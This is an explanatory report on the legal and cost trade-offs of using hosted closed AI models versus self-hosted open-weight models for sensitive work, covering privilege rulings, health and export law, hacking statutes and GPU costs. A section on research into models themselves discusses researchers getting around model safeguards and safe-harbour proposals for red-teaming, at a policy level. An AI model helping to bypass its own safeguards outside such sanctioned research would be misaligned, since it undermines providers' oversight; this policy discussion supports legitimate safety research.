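A contract gives the customer a legal claim if the provider breaks a promise, but it does not show that the provider deleted anything. Customers can check a few points. Bedrock's error message, for instance, confirms that a model is unavailable under the chosen setting. An organisation could also put a decoy password in a prompt and watch whether anyone tries to use it. An attempt would reveal a leak, but a lack of attempts would be little evidence that the prompt stayed private.

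An independent auditor could also check whether deleted text is gone, compare the access log with the reviewers' work, and trace where the training data came from. OpenAI says that independent auditors have validated its testing and monitoring of data protection. Such audits cover a chosen set of controls over a limited period, so a customer has to ask whether they included the system it will use. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company had published an independent audit of its new monitoring design as of August. OpenAI has since published a technical paper on Private Safety Processing, which lets outsiders examine the design but does not confirm that OpenAI's servers follow it.

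The same article points out that a company's software can see the text even if its employees cannot, which buyers often miss. The article favors the simpler policies of the large cloud companies, and discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board. His board seat doesn't change the fact that software can see the text, a problem that one technology partly addresses.

### Confidential computing

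Confidential computing uses special processors to hide data from whoever operates the machine. The processor encrypts a protected area of memory with a key that the operator does not have, and decrypts the contents only inside the chip. The customer's computer first requests proof of what software is running in the protected area. The chip calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's computer sends the prompt only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the expected one, and it encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can decrypt it.

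If everything works, neither the host's administrators nor an intruder who has taken over the rest of the machine can read the prompt in memory. The customer also has evidence of which program received the text, and a contract cannot provide that.

The fingerprint identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. The check will still succeed if the approved software logs prompts or sends alerts to the developer. Somebody has to inspect the software and confirm that it produces that fingerprint. This is easier with an open-weight model, because an outside expert can obtain the weights and, if the host publishes the rest of its software, rebuild the whole system and compare the fingerprints. With a closed model, the customer would normally have to trust the developer or an auditor about what software the fingerprint identifies.

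The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory, in some cases by attaching equipment to the machine, and a host always has the physical access this requires. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a curious employee or a remote intruder than against a host determined to read the prompts.

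## Statutes and court rulings on confidentiality and research liability

A customer may break the law by sending a prompt to a provider, or lose a legal protection for the text, even if the provider honors its contract. The research itself may also be unlawful, whichever model helped with it. Nearly all the rulings that apply the relevant laws to prompts date from 2026, and most come from American trial courts, which do not bind one another.

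### Legal privilege

American law protects legal preparation in two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that someone prepares because they expect litigation. After a break-in, a hospital's lawyers may want to use these protections to keep the engineer's analysis from patients who sue.

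In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York let prosecutors read about 31 documents that the FBI had seized from Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges. Heppner had used Claude to prepare the documents, which concerned his possible defence. Rakoff found that the chats were not communications with a lawyer, because Claude is not one, and were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on prompts and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers also had not asked him to use Claude. In a footnote, Rakoff added that Heppner had waived privilege in any information from his lawyers that he typed into Claude.

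The result could be different when lawyers direct the work. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then arguably count as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant or other expert sometimes does. A hospital that wants to protect an incident analysis therefore has good reason to have its lawyers commission the work and approve the model, though the court in Heppner's case did not have to decide whether that would be enough.

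Other courts have given work product more protection. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff first announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff without a lawyer to hand over material about the use of ChatGPT. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker Of Court Rulings On Legal Privilege And Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reports that the judge in that case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, held that the protection is waived only by disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. According to Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, the judge called AI programs "tools, not persons" and warned that the opposite rule would destroy work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting program. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado agreed in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), comparing AI services to email, which also passes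 through other companies' computers. A Texas judge followed both decisions in June and expressly rejected *Heppner*, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

The courts disagree less than this suggests. Telling almost any outsider can waive attorney-client privilege, whereas work product usually loses its protection only if an opponent is likely to get it. Sharing material with OpenAI can therefore waive privilege, but it usually leaves work product protected because OpenAI is seldom the opponent. The Michigan, Colorado and Texas decisions all concerned work product, so they do not show that a chat with a hosted model is privileged. The courts mainly disagree about material that a client prepares alone. Rakoff held that the work-product doctrine protects lawyers' thinking. The Colorado court relied on the federal rules for civil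 cases, which protect documents prepared by a "party", and noted that Heppner was a criminal defendant with lawyers of his own.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling, arguing that a chatbot is more like a conversation partner than a writing tool. The translator example is a good objection to the confidentiality part of the ruling, but it has less force against Rakoff's point that Heppner sought legal analysis on his own initiative.

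A business contract that forbids training and disclosure would weaken Rakoff's argument about confidentiality, and self-hosting would remove it. Rakoff also contrasted the chats with confidential notes a client makes to show a lawyer. A document written with a local model looks much more like such notes, but a local model is not a lawyer either, and no court seems to have ruled on a case involving one.

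In Britain, the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) goes further than *Heppner*. The tribunal stated that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. It named Microsoft Copilot as a closed alternative without these risks. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* points out that the tools the tribunal called open-source are proprietary hosted services. OpenAI does not publish its customers' prompts on the internet, and Barrister Magazine's *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* also questions the tribunal's account of what happens to an uploaded document.

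The case was about invented citations, so the remark was not necessary to the outcome and other courts need not follow it. English lawyers still have reason to be careful, because the tribunal said that such an upload might justify a report to their regulator. A firm that took the tribunal's wording literally might ban even an open-weight model running on its own server, where the documents never leave the building.

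### Court orders, expert evidence and records

Litigants often have to give each other confidential files under a protective order, which limits how the recipient may use them. In its March ruling, the Colorado court set conditions for putting such files into an AI platform. The contract must forbid the provider to train on the text, or to share it with others unless delivering the service requires that. It must also let the user have the text deleted, and the user must keep written proof of these terms. The court acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap services, and that people without lawyers would suffer most.

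A later case concerned files that the user never deliberately uploaded. Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over trademarks, kept Airbnb's confidential files in a folder on his own drive and let OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, work there. A magistrate judge ruled on 2 December that this counted as submitting the files to an AI tool (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Doing so broke the protective order because Tillman had not first certified the required safeguards in writing. He also admitted that he could not vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems.

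The ruling interprets one order in one case, but its reasoning fits how desktop agents work. Although the program runs on the user's computer, the model that reads the files runs on the provider's servers. An engineer who opens a folder in a desktop agent should assume the provider may receive anything in it.

Running the model locally would avoid that, but it might not satisfy the court. The Kansas judge barred Tillman from reviewing Airbnb's confidential material with any AI-enabled program, which includes one on his own machine. The Colorado wording is harder to apply to a local model. It covers any AI platform unless a contract binds "the AI provider", and a person who runs a downloaded model may have no provider to sign a contract with. The safest course is to ask for an order that mentions self-hosting.

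A federal judge held that the other side was entitled to the prompts an expert witness's team had used to choose documents for her to review, because the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions. Her team had not kept a complete record, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). An expert who ran the model on her own machines would presumably have the same duty to disclose.

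Zero data retention can make it hard to establish later what a model did. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told prosecutors to consider whether a company under investigation can give a reliable account of how it used AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo names zero data retention as a choice they should test for reasonableness. The memo creates no new duty to keep records, but a company that asks its provider to store nothing would do well to keep its own log, as would a company that runs its own model.

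### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. An owner who is careless with the information can lose legal protection for it, even if no one steals it.

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes *Trinidad v. OpenAI* as the first decision to address what happens when a trade secret's owner enters it into a generative AI service. Rebecca Trinidad accused OpenAI of taking methods she had developed while using ChatGPT. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected her trade-secret claim. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026), the court did so because she had voluntarily disclosed the information on a consumer account whose terms did not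 require OpenAI to keep it confidential.

Trinidad had no lawyer, and she was suing the company she had given the information to. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a business used a paid account and a rival stole its files. Ropes & Gray expects the result to depend on the account's terms, and considers the risk lower with a local model or with a contract that forbids training, limits human review and gives the customer deletion and audit rights. A company with unpublished research could rely on either, but it would have less to prove if it used a local model.

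If a client's confidentiality agreement forbids disclosure to third parties, an employee who sends the client's code to a hosted model may breach the agreement even if the code remains a trade secret.

### Patients' and other personal data

Under HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, a hospital discloses patient information whenever it gives an outsider access to that information. It can lawfully use a hosted model if the provider signs a business associate agreement, a contract to protect the information and report breaches. Zero data retention does not replace this agreement. In 2016 guidance on cloud computing, the US health department said that even a company that stores only encrypted records, without the key, needs one. A model provider has to decrypt the text, so the requirement should apply to it at least as strongly.

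Deleting patients' names from the log does not meet HIPAA's simplest test for anonymisation, which requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier. These include internet addresses, device numbers and all dates more precise than a year, which the hospital engineer needs to trace the intruder. Alternatively, a qualified expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. If the engineer sends the log without an agreement or proper anonymisation, the hospital must treat the disclosure as a breach and notify patients unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

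A hospital that runs the model itself needs no such agreement with a model provider, but it must still secure the machine and give staff no more patient information than they need for the task.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any handling of personal data, including analysis on an organisation's own computers. The clinic in Frankfurt needs a legal ground for sorting patients' letters with either kind of model, and a further ground because the letters concern health. If it uses a hosted model, it also needs a data-processing contract with the provider and, if the letters leave the EU, a lawful basis for the transfer. A 2023 European Commission decision provides that basis for transfers to US companies that have joined a certification scheme. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. German doctors also commit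 a crime if they reveal patients' secrets without permission, although they may use contractors they have bound to secrecy.

A provider that uses a clinic's prompts for its own purposes, such as training, becomes responsible for them in its own right, and the clinic needs a legal ground for sharing them. It is less clear whether scanning prompts for misuse is the provider's own purpose or part of the service.

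Replacing names with codes may help. In a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from them. They remain personal data for the sender, who has the key, so the clinic would still have to comply with the GDPR.

Users who self-host a model may also end up holding personal data contained in it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people can sometimes extract the data from it. The Board expects organisations that deploy a model to make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully. This is hard with an open-weight model whose developer has not published the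 training data, and regulators have not settled how thorough the check must be.

### Export-controlled technical data

US export controls cover listed goods and technical information about them, such as the design of a satellite part. Sending that information abroad electronically is an export. Letting a foreign national read it inside the United States is also an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Published information is exempt, as is most basic research that a university intends to publish.

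The US Commerce Department's rules contain an exception for encrypted data, which lets companies store controlled files in the cloud. Sending or storing a file does not count as an export if four conditions hold:

1. The information is unclassified.
2. The encryption is end-to-end.
3. The encryption meets a US government standard or is equally effective.
4. Nobody intentionally stores the file in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo.

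The State Department has a similar exception for military technical data.

The second condition, end-to-end encryption, is a problem for model providers. It requires that the file stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party get the means to decrypt it. A storage company can meet this condition because it can keep a file without reading it, but a model provider's server must decrypt the prompt to compute an answer. If the provider is a third party, it has the key and the exception does not apply. If the provider is the intended recipient, the customer has given it the information in readable form, and has to ask where the server is and who can see the text.

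A prompt needs no exception if it stays on American servers and no foreign national reads it. Customers who need this usually buy a government cloud service that promises domestic servers and restricts which staff have access. Global routing of the kind Amazon uses for Ergo's European customers would be unsuitable. Confidential computing might qualify for the exception because the provider arguably never holds the key, but no published decision appears to have tested this.

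A laboratory that runs its own model avoids these questions, but it can still make a deemed export if it lets a foreign colleague use a model with access to the controlled files.

The EU's rules on dual-use goods also treat electronic transmission out of the EU as an export, and have no general exception for encrypted files. In the United States, security researchers get some relief because the controls on technology for intrusion software do not apply to vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

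### Computer intrusion and software locks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter files or areas that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to see. A hospital engineer can therefore take apart a strange program found on the hospital's own server without breaking the Act, but risks breaking it by tracing the intruder and logging in to the intruder's server.

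The offence is the same whichever model wrote the exploit. According to Robinson, the attorney general's December memo states, "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense," where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

In May 2022, the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The research must consist solely of testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money to keep quiet does not qualify. The department also told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

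The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not change the statute, so the department can withdraw it. State prosecutors may still bring charges under state law, and companies can sue under the federal act if their losses are large enough, usually at least $5,000.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime and has had no defence for researchers. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one. Protection in the EU varies by country. Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in 2025 adopted legal protection for researchers who follow set rules, including promptly reporting what they find.

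Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including the software in a medical device. The US Copyright Office reviews exemptions every three years. The current exemption for good-faith security research, renewed in October 2024, covers people who have lawfully acquired the device or have its owner's permission. A hospital can therefore allow tests on a pump it owns even if the manufacturer objects. The exemption does not cover giving others tools to bypass locks, so a researcher who publishes a program that a model wrote for this purpose takes a further risk. The EU's highest court held in *Top System* (2021) that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors in it.

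### Research on the models themselves

Some researchers test the AI model itself, for instance by trying to get a closed model to give dangerous instructions or by measuring its bias. In the 2024 copyright review, they asked for an exemption to get around a model's safeguards for such work. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but refused the exemption because it found too little evidence that Section 1201 was preventing the research. Researchers mostly feared that companies would suspend their accounts, which a copyright exemption could not prevent. It is also doubtful whether persuading a model to answer a forbidden question breaks a technical lock.

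The account suspensions rest on contract law. Providers' terms forbid users to bypass safeguards, and a provider can close a violator's account without proving harm in court. It may also report the user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it may refer a case to the police if its reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The privacy policy that Rakoff quoted allowed Anthropic to give personal data to government authorities even without a subpoena. A researcher whose prompts imitate an attacker's depends on a reviewer to recognise the difference.

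In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who do safety research in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The legal promise is not to sue them, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts. To keep impostors out, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues argued that without such protection, companies end up choosing their own critics, because only researchers they favour can work safely.

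An attacker can claim to be a researcher. Vetting addresses this fairly well, but it takes time and again excludes people without an institutional affiliation. A promise not to sue also binds only the company that makes it, and no company can promise immunity from prosecution.

Providers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, and run separate reward programmes for some kinds of safeguard failure. In January 2026, HackerOne, which manages such programmes, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that its customers can adopt. The vetted access programmes resemble the technical half of the proposal, but they cover only cybersecurity, and the provider alone decides who gets access.

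The strongest commitment is in the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators to whom they give access, as long as the evaluators do not misuse that access. The code is voluntary and does not protect researchers whom a company has not accepted as evaluators.

Someone can study a downloaded model without an account that a provider could close. The developer's licence may still restrict what they do, as Amazon's does for copies of Ergo without safeguards, but a developer that doesn't see the prompts will rarely learn of a breach.

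### Who pays when the output causes harm

A model might reproduce someone else's copyrighted code in an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to defend their business customers against the resulting copyright claims and to pay any damages, which is called an indemnity. The indemnity typically does not apply if the customer switched off a filter, altered the output in a way that caused the infringement, or should have known that the output infringed. Users of free accounts generally get no indemnity.

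Open-weight licences, by contrast, protect the developer. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, supplies the model "as is" and excludes any warranty or developer liability. Parts of this exclusion may not hold everywhere, as German law does not let anyone exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance. In practice, however, a company that hosts the model itself pays any claims against the company. A company can sometimes buy protection by renting an open-weight model instead. IBM, for example, indemnifies customers who use its open-weight Granite models on IBM's own platform.

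Holding a model's weights may itself be a copyright problem. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics its models had memorised, treating them as copies inside the model. A week earlier, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that a model which does not store its training images is not an infringing copy of them. Both disputes continued on appeal. If the Munich view prevails, a German company that downloads a model could be copying whatever the model has memorised. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model does not face this risk.

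Vendors' indemnities do not normally cover wrong answers. If a model misreads the strange program and the hospital restores its server too early, the hospital bears the loss under either arrangement, apart from any small sum the vendor's contract allows. Injured people may be able to sue the developer. According to *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026), a California court coordinated twelve product-liability cases against OpenAI in February 2026, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. Those cases may decide whether American courts treat a chatbot as a product.

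The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries and certain other losses that defective software causes to individuals. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the whole product. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market is also liable for the whole product. A hospital could not use the directive to recover its own business losses.

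### Duties on those who modify a model

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. A company that retrains an open-weight model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 draw the line at a third of the original computation:

C_modification > ⅓ × C_original

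where each C counts the arithmetic operations used in training. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations for a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

Few users will come near these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. If a clinic retrains a model on 100 million tokens of its own letters, and the model uses 50 billion weights for each token, the training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 3 × 10^19 operations. That is about a thousandth of the lower limit and a hundred-thousandth of the higher one. Even a company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes.

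A company's legal duties depend more on how it uses a model than on whether it retrains it. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, such as one for sorting emergency patients, becomes the provider of that system and must meet the testing and documentation duties once those duties apply. This includes closed models, so a company that rents a model from OpenAI would have the same duties.

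### A consultant testing a client's software

An American consultant agrees to look for flaws in a client's appointment software, which clinics use. The contract lets the consultant read the source code and attack a test server, but forbids disclosing the code to third parties. The client has carelessly copied some real patients' records to the test server. The software also sends payments through another company's server.

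If the consultant opens the code in a desktop agent that uses a closed model, the Kansas ruling suggests that the provider has received the code, even though the folder never moved. The consultant needs the client's written consent and a business account with suitable terms. The patients' records require a business associate agreement with the provider. The consultant may also need vetted access to write an exploit, and Anthropic requires separate approval for client work.

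The consultant could instead run GLM-5.3 on their own machine. No one else would then receive the code or the records, and no provider could close the consultant's account in the middle of the job. The contract with the client would still apply, and some clients ban all AI tools. The consultant would also still need an agreement with the client about the patients' records, because the consultant is also an outside party.

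If the exploit reaches the payment company's server, the consultant has no authorisation there, whichever model they used, because the client could not give permission to enter a system it does not own. The payment company may sue even if federal prosecutors accept that the research was in good faith.

| Question | Closed model from its developer | Self-hosted open-weight model | State of the law |
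|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new third party receive the code? | Yes | No, unless a connected tool sends it out | Clear for ordinary uploads; few rulings on agents |
| Do the patients' records need a contract with the model provider? | Yes | No | Settled |
| Can a provider stop the work? | Yes, under its terms | No, though the licence may forbid some uses | Settled |
| May the consultant enter the payment company's server? | No | No | Settled, apart from how far prosecutors' policy protects researchers |
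| Can an opponent in court obtain the prompts? | Possibly, from the consultant or the provider | Possibly, from the consultant | Open; courts disagree on work product |
| Who pays if a suggested fix copies someone's code? | Often the vendor, within the indemnity | The consultant or the client | Contracts are clear; copyright in outputs and weights is open |

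## The cost of self-hosting and who does it

The consultant who wants to run GLM-5.3 on their own computer needs far more graphics processor (GPU) memory than most people have. The model can only answer at a useful speed if its weights fit in that memory, and the GPU in a gaming PC has a few dozen gigabytes at most.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model in gigabytes is roughly

memory = weights in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

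GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, each have 744 billion weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. Either model needs 744 GB at 8 bits per weight or 372 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need 1,400 GB at 4 bits. Real files are usually larger because developers keep the parts most sensitive to rounding at higher precision. K3's 1.56-terabyte download averages about 4.5 bits per weight. NVIDIA's 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 takes up 465 GB, or 5 bits per weight, according to *zai-org/GLM-5.2*, a set-up guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

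The server also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again to produce the next token. The cloud company Vultr loaded GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size, onto a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Each GPU held 96 GB of weights and had 69 GB left for working memory, enough for about 690,000 tokens. That is plenty for dozens of short requests, but not for one request containing a million tokens of server logs. According to vLLM, storing the intermediate results in 8 bits makes room for a million tokens on this hardware.

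| Hardware | GPU memory | Purchase price | Rent per hour, on demand | Example of what fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation with 2 RTX PRO 6000 | 192 GB | $32,500 | – | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Server with 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | $320,000–420,000 | $65.12 | GLM-5.2 at 8 bits |
| Server with 8 B200 | 1,440 GB | $400,000–500,000 | $115.04 | GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, million-token texts |
| Server with 8 B300 | 2,160 GB | $400,000–500,000 | $150.40 | Kimi K3 |

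The rents are list prices from the cloud company CoreWeave in early December 2026. IntuitionLabs collected the purchase prices of the H200 and B200 servers from third-party guides. The other two purchase prices come from *If I Buy GPUs to Self-Host GLM and DeepSeek* (2026), a set of payback calculations from July.

Sellers disagree about whether K3 can run on a single eight-GPU server. Yotta Labs (2026) considers this unrealistic, but its calculation assumes GPUs with 192 GB of memory each. AMD has published instructions for running K3 on one server with eight 288 GB GPUs. But Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more processors for serving K3 to many users, according to Northflank, which sells hosting.

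### Mixture-of-experts models

GLM-5.2 and K3 need all this memory even though they use only a small part of it at any moment. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In GLM-5.2, the router picks 8 of 256 experts in each such layer, and the layer also uses one more expert for every token. Each token uses about 40 billion of GLM-5.2's 744 billion weights. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion.

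This design cuts computation by more than 90%, but it saves no memory because the next token may need different experts. It therefore favours companies with many customers, which can process dozens of requests together and keep most of the experts in use. A single user pays for the same memory but leaves most of it idle.

### Compressed and smaller models

Quantization, or storing each weight with fewer bits, is the main way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, and small groups of weights share a scaling factor that limits the rounding error. *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* reduced GLM-5.2's expert weights from 755 GB to 368 GB. The developers' own tests of reasoning, long texts and tool use showed no difference from the 8-bit version beyond measurement noise. The freed memory also doubled the longest text an H200 server could handle, from about 500,000 tokens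 to a million.

Compressing the model much further does harm quality. At 2 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would need 186 GB, which would barely fit in the workstation in the table and leave almost no working memory. Telnyx reports a measurable loss of quality at this level. It sells hosted models and so has an interest in discouraging people from running their own, but the loss is plausible because 2 bits allow only four possible values per weight. Performance on long security tasks may drop more than published tests of compressed models show, because small errors add up and most of those tests use shorter tasks.

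A smaller model is often a better choice for a workstation than a large one compressed to 2 bits per weight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active per token, and the official download takes up about 160 GB. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year or less. Mozilla's September 2026 comparison found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below. The clinic in Frankfurt might never notice such a gap when it sorts letters by urgency, but someone reverse-engineering unfamiliar malware probably would.

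### Renting a server or paying per token

An organisation that wants to use GLM-5.3 can pay a host per token or rent a whole server and run the model there. A rented server offers partial privacy, since no model provider receives the prompts and the user controls the software, but the cloud company still owns the machine.

Suppose that each request contains 8,192 tokens of new text and gets an answer of 2,048 tokens. Cloudflare hosts GLM-5.3 for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, so one request costs

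(8,192 × $1.40 + 2,048 × $4.40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0205

The cloud company Lambda ran this workload with GLM-5.2 on a server with eight B200s, handling 32 requests at a time. The faster of its two set-ups produced 1,454 output tokens per second, which is 2,556 finished requests per hour. Cloudflare would charge about $52 for the same requests. If H is what the server costs per hour, the user breaks even when the server is busy for a share of the time equal to

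u = H ÷ $52

| How the user gets the server | Cost per hour | Share of full load needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Rented on demand from CoreWeave | $115 | 220% (never) |
| Rented from CoreWeave at the spot price | $40 | 77% |
| Bought for $450,000 and used for four years, with electricity | $15 | 29% |
| The same, with one engineer at $200,000 a year | $38 | 73% |
| The same, with two engineers | $61 | 116% (never) |

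A user who rents on demand pays more than twice the hosted price even if the server is always in use. Spot rental is far cheaper because the cloud company can take the server back at short notice, which also makes it a poor choice during a break-in. The four-year life and the salary are assumptions, and the electricity cost is that of a similar B300 server. Someone who already employs suitable engineers, and needs only part of their time, would break even sooner.

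A B200 server could exceed Lambda's figure by handling more requests at once, although each user would wait longer. According to vLLM, tests on random text also understate real speed, because a common shortcut, in which the model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, works less well on random text. The on-demand server would still have to be more than twice as fast to compete.

Rental prices vary even more than speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* puts the retail price of an H200 at $2.05 per hour, a quarter of CoreWeave's $8.14. At $2.05, GLM-5 costs 99 cents per million tokens on requests with eight times as much input as output. Cloudflare charges $1.73 for the same mix, so a user renting at $2.05 would break even with Cloudflare at 57% of full load. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median posted price for the latest generation of GPUs rose from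 $2.12 per hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips and sellers changed over that time.

Large hosts pay much less, and an organisation with one server will rarely match their cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a B200 costs a big cloud company that owns it $1.73 per hour, while CoreWeave's on-demand customers pay $14.38. At the owner's rate, GLM-5.3 costs 6 to 11 cents per million tokens on long agent tasks, where the same text passes through the model repeatedly.

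### Why payback estimates differ so much

*If I Buy GPUs to Self-Host GLM and DeepSeek* calculates that hardware running the same model can pay for itself within months or take decades, depending on what it replaces. A $400,000 H200 server running GLM-5.2 pays for itself in 1.15 years if it replaces hosted requests at full price. For an agent that rereads 80,000 tokens at each of 13 steps, a B300 server takes less than three months, because repeated text makes up most of the hosted bill even at the reduced rate, which was 26 cents per million tokens for GLM-5.2. If the same server replaces flat-rate coding subscriptions at $1,344 a year each, it does the work of only about 29 of them and takes 22 to 27 years to pay for itself.

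All three results assume that the server runs at full load day and night, and they leave out staff, rack space and breakdowns. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) more cautiously lists a monthly capacity of 506.9 million tokens for hardware that produces 800 tokens per second. That implies 176 hours of work a month, or eight hours a day for 22 days. With those hours, the payback time rises from 1.15 years to about five and a half years, by which time the hardware may be obsolete.

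Self-hosting is easier to justify on price if the alternative is a closed model. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Is GLM-5.2 cheaper than the frontier?*. The request above would cost 18 cents, nine times as much as with hosted GLM-5.3, and even the on-demand server would break even at 24% of full load. The real saving is smaller, because GLM-5.2 tends to use more output tokens for the same job and is less capable. Nearly all of the saving is also available from a host, so a low price is seldom a reason to self-host an open-weight model, though it is a reason to use one.

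People with sensitive work are mostly paying for confidentiality and control, and the price can be modest. Suppose the clinic in Frankfurt sorts 500 letters a day on 250 days a year, with 2,000 tokens in each letter and 200 in each answer. Hosted GLM-5.3 would cost about $460 a year. The workstation would cost about $9,500 a year, with its price spread over four years and electricity at American prices. The clinic would therefore pay roughly $9,000 more a year to keep the letters in the building, plus someone's time to look after the machine. Incident response is also cheap, because a team needs the hardware only briefly. It could rent CoreWeave's B200 server for 24 hours for $2,761.

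There are also options in between. Featherless AI offers a dedicated server with GLM-5.2 from $7,592 a month, according to its *From expensive closed-source AI factories to efficient open-source factories*. That is about a tenth of the on-demand price of CoreWeave's B200 server for the same period. The company says one telecoms customer cut its bill for a steady workload by 95%, though it has a commercial interest in that claim. The customer gets a predictable bill and a server to itself, but Featherless still runs the machine that processes the prompts.

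### Running the server

An organisation that runs a private model needs staff to maintain it, partly because the software changes quickly. vLLM's guide to GLM-5.2 requires at least version 0.24.0 of vLLM, but its install instructions already use 0.28.0. It also recommends updating if speculative decoding, which speeds up output by guessing tokens ahead, performs badly. Each update can fix a security flaw or break something, so the organisation has to test it first. Servers also fail sometimes, and adding a spare to a single-server setup doubles the hardware cost. A hospital that keeps a model for emergencies such as a security breach has to start it regularly, or it may not discover a fault until it needs the model.

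In a survey for Mozilla, 27% of developers using open models named infrastructure costs as a challenge, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% named maintenance, and 23% named the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Developers who had stopped using open models named costs and compliance about as often as current users did, but named operational problems more often.

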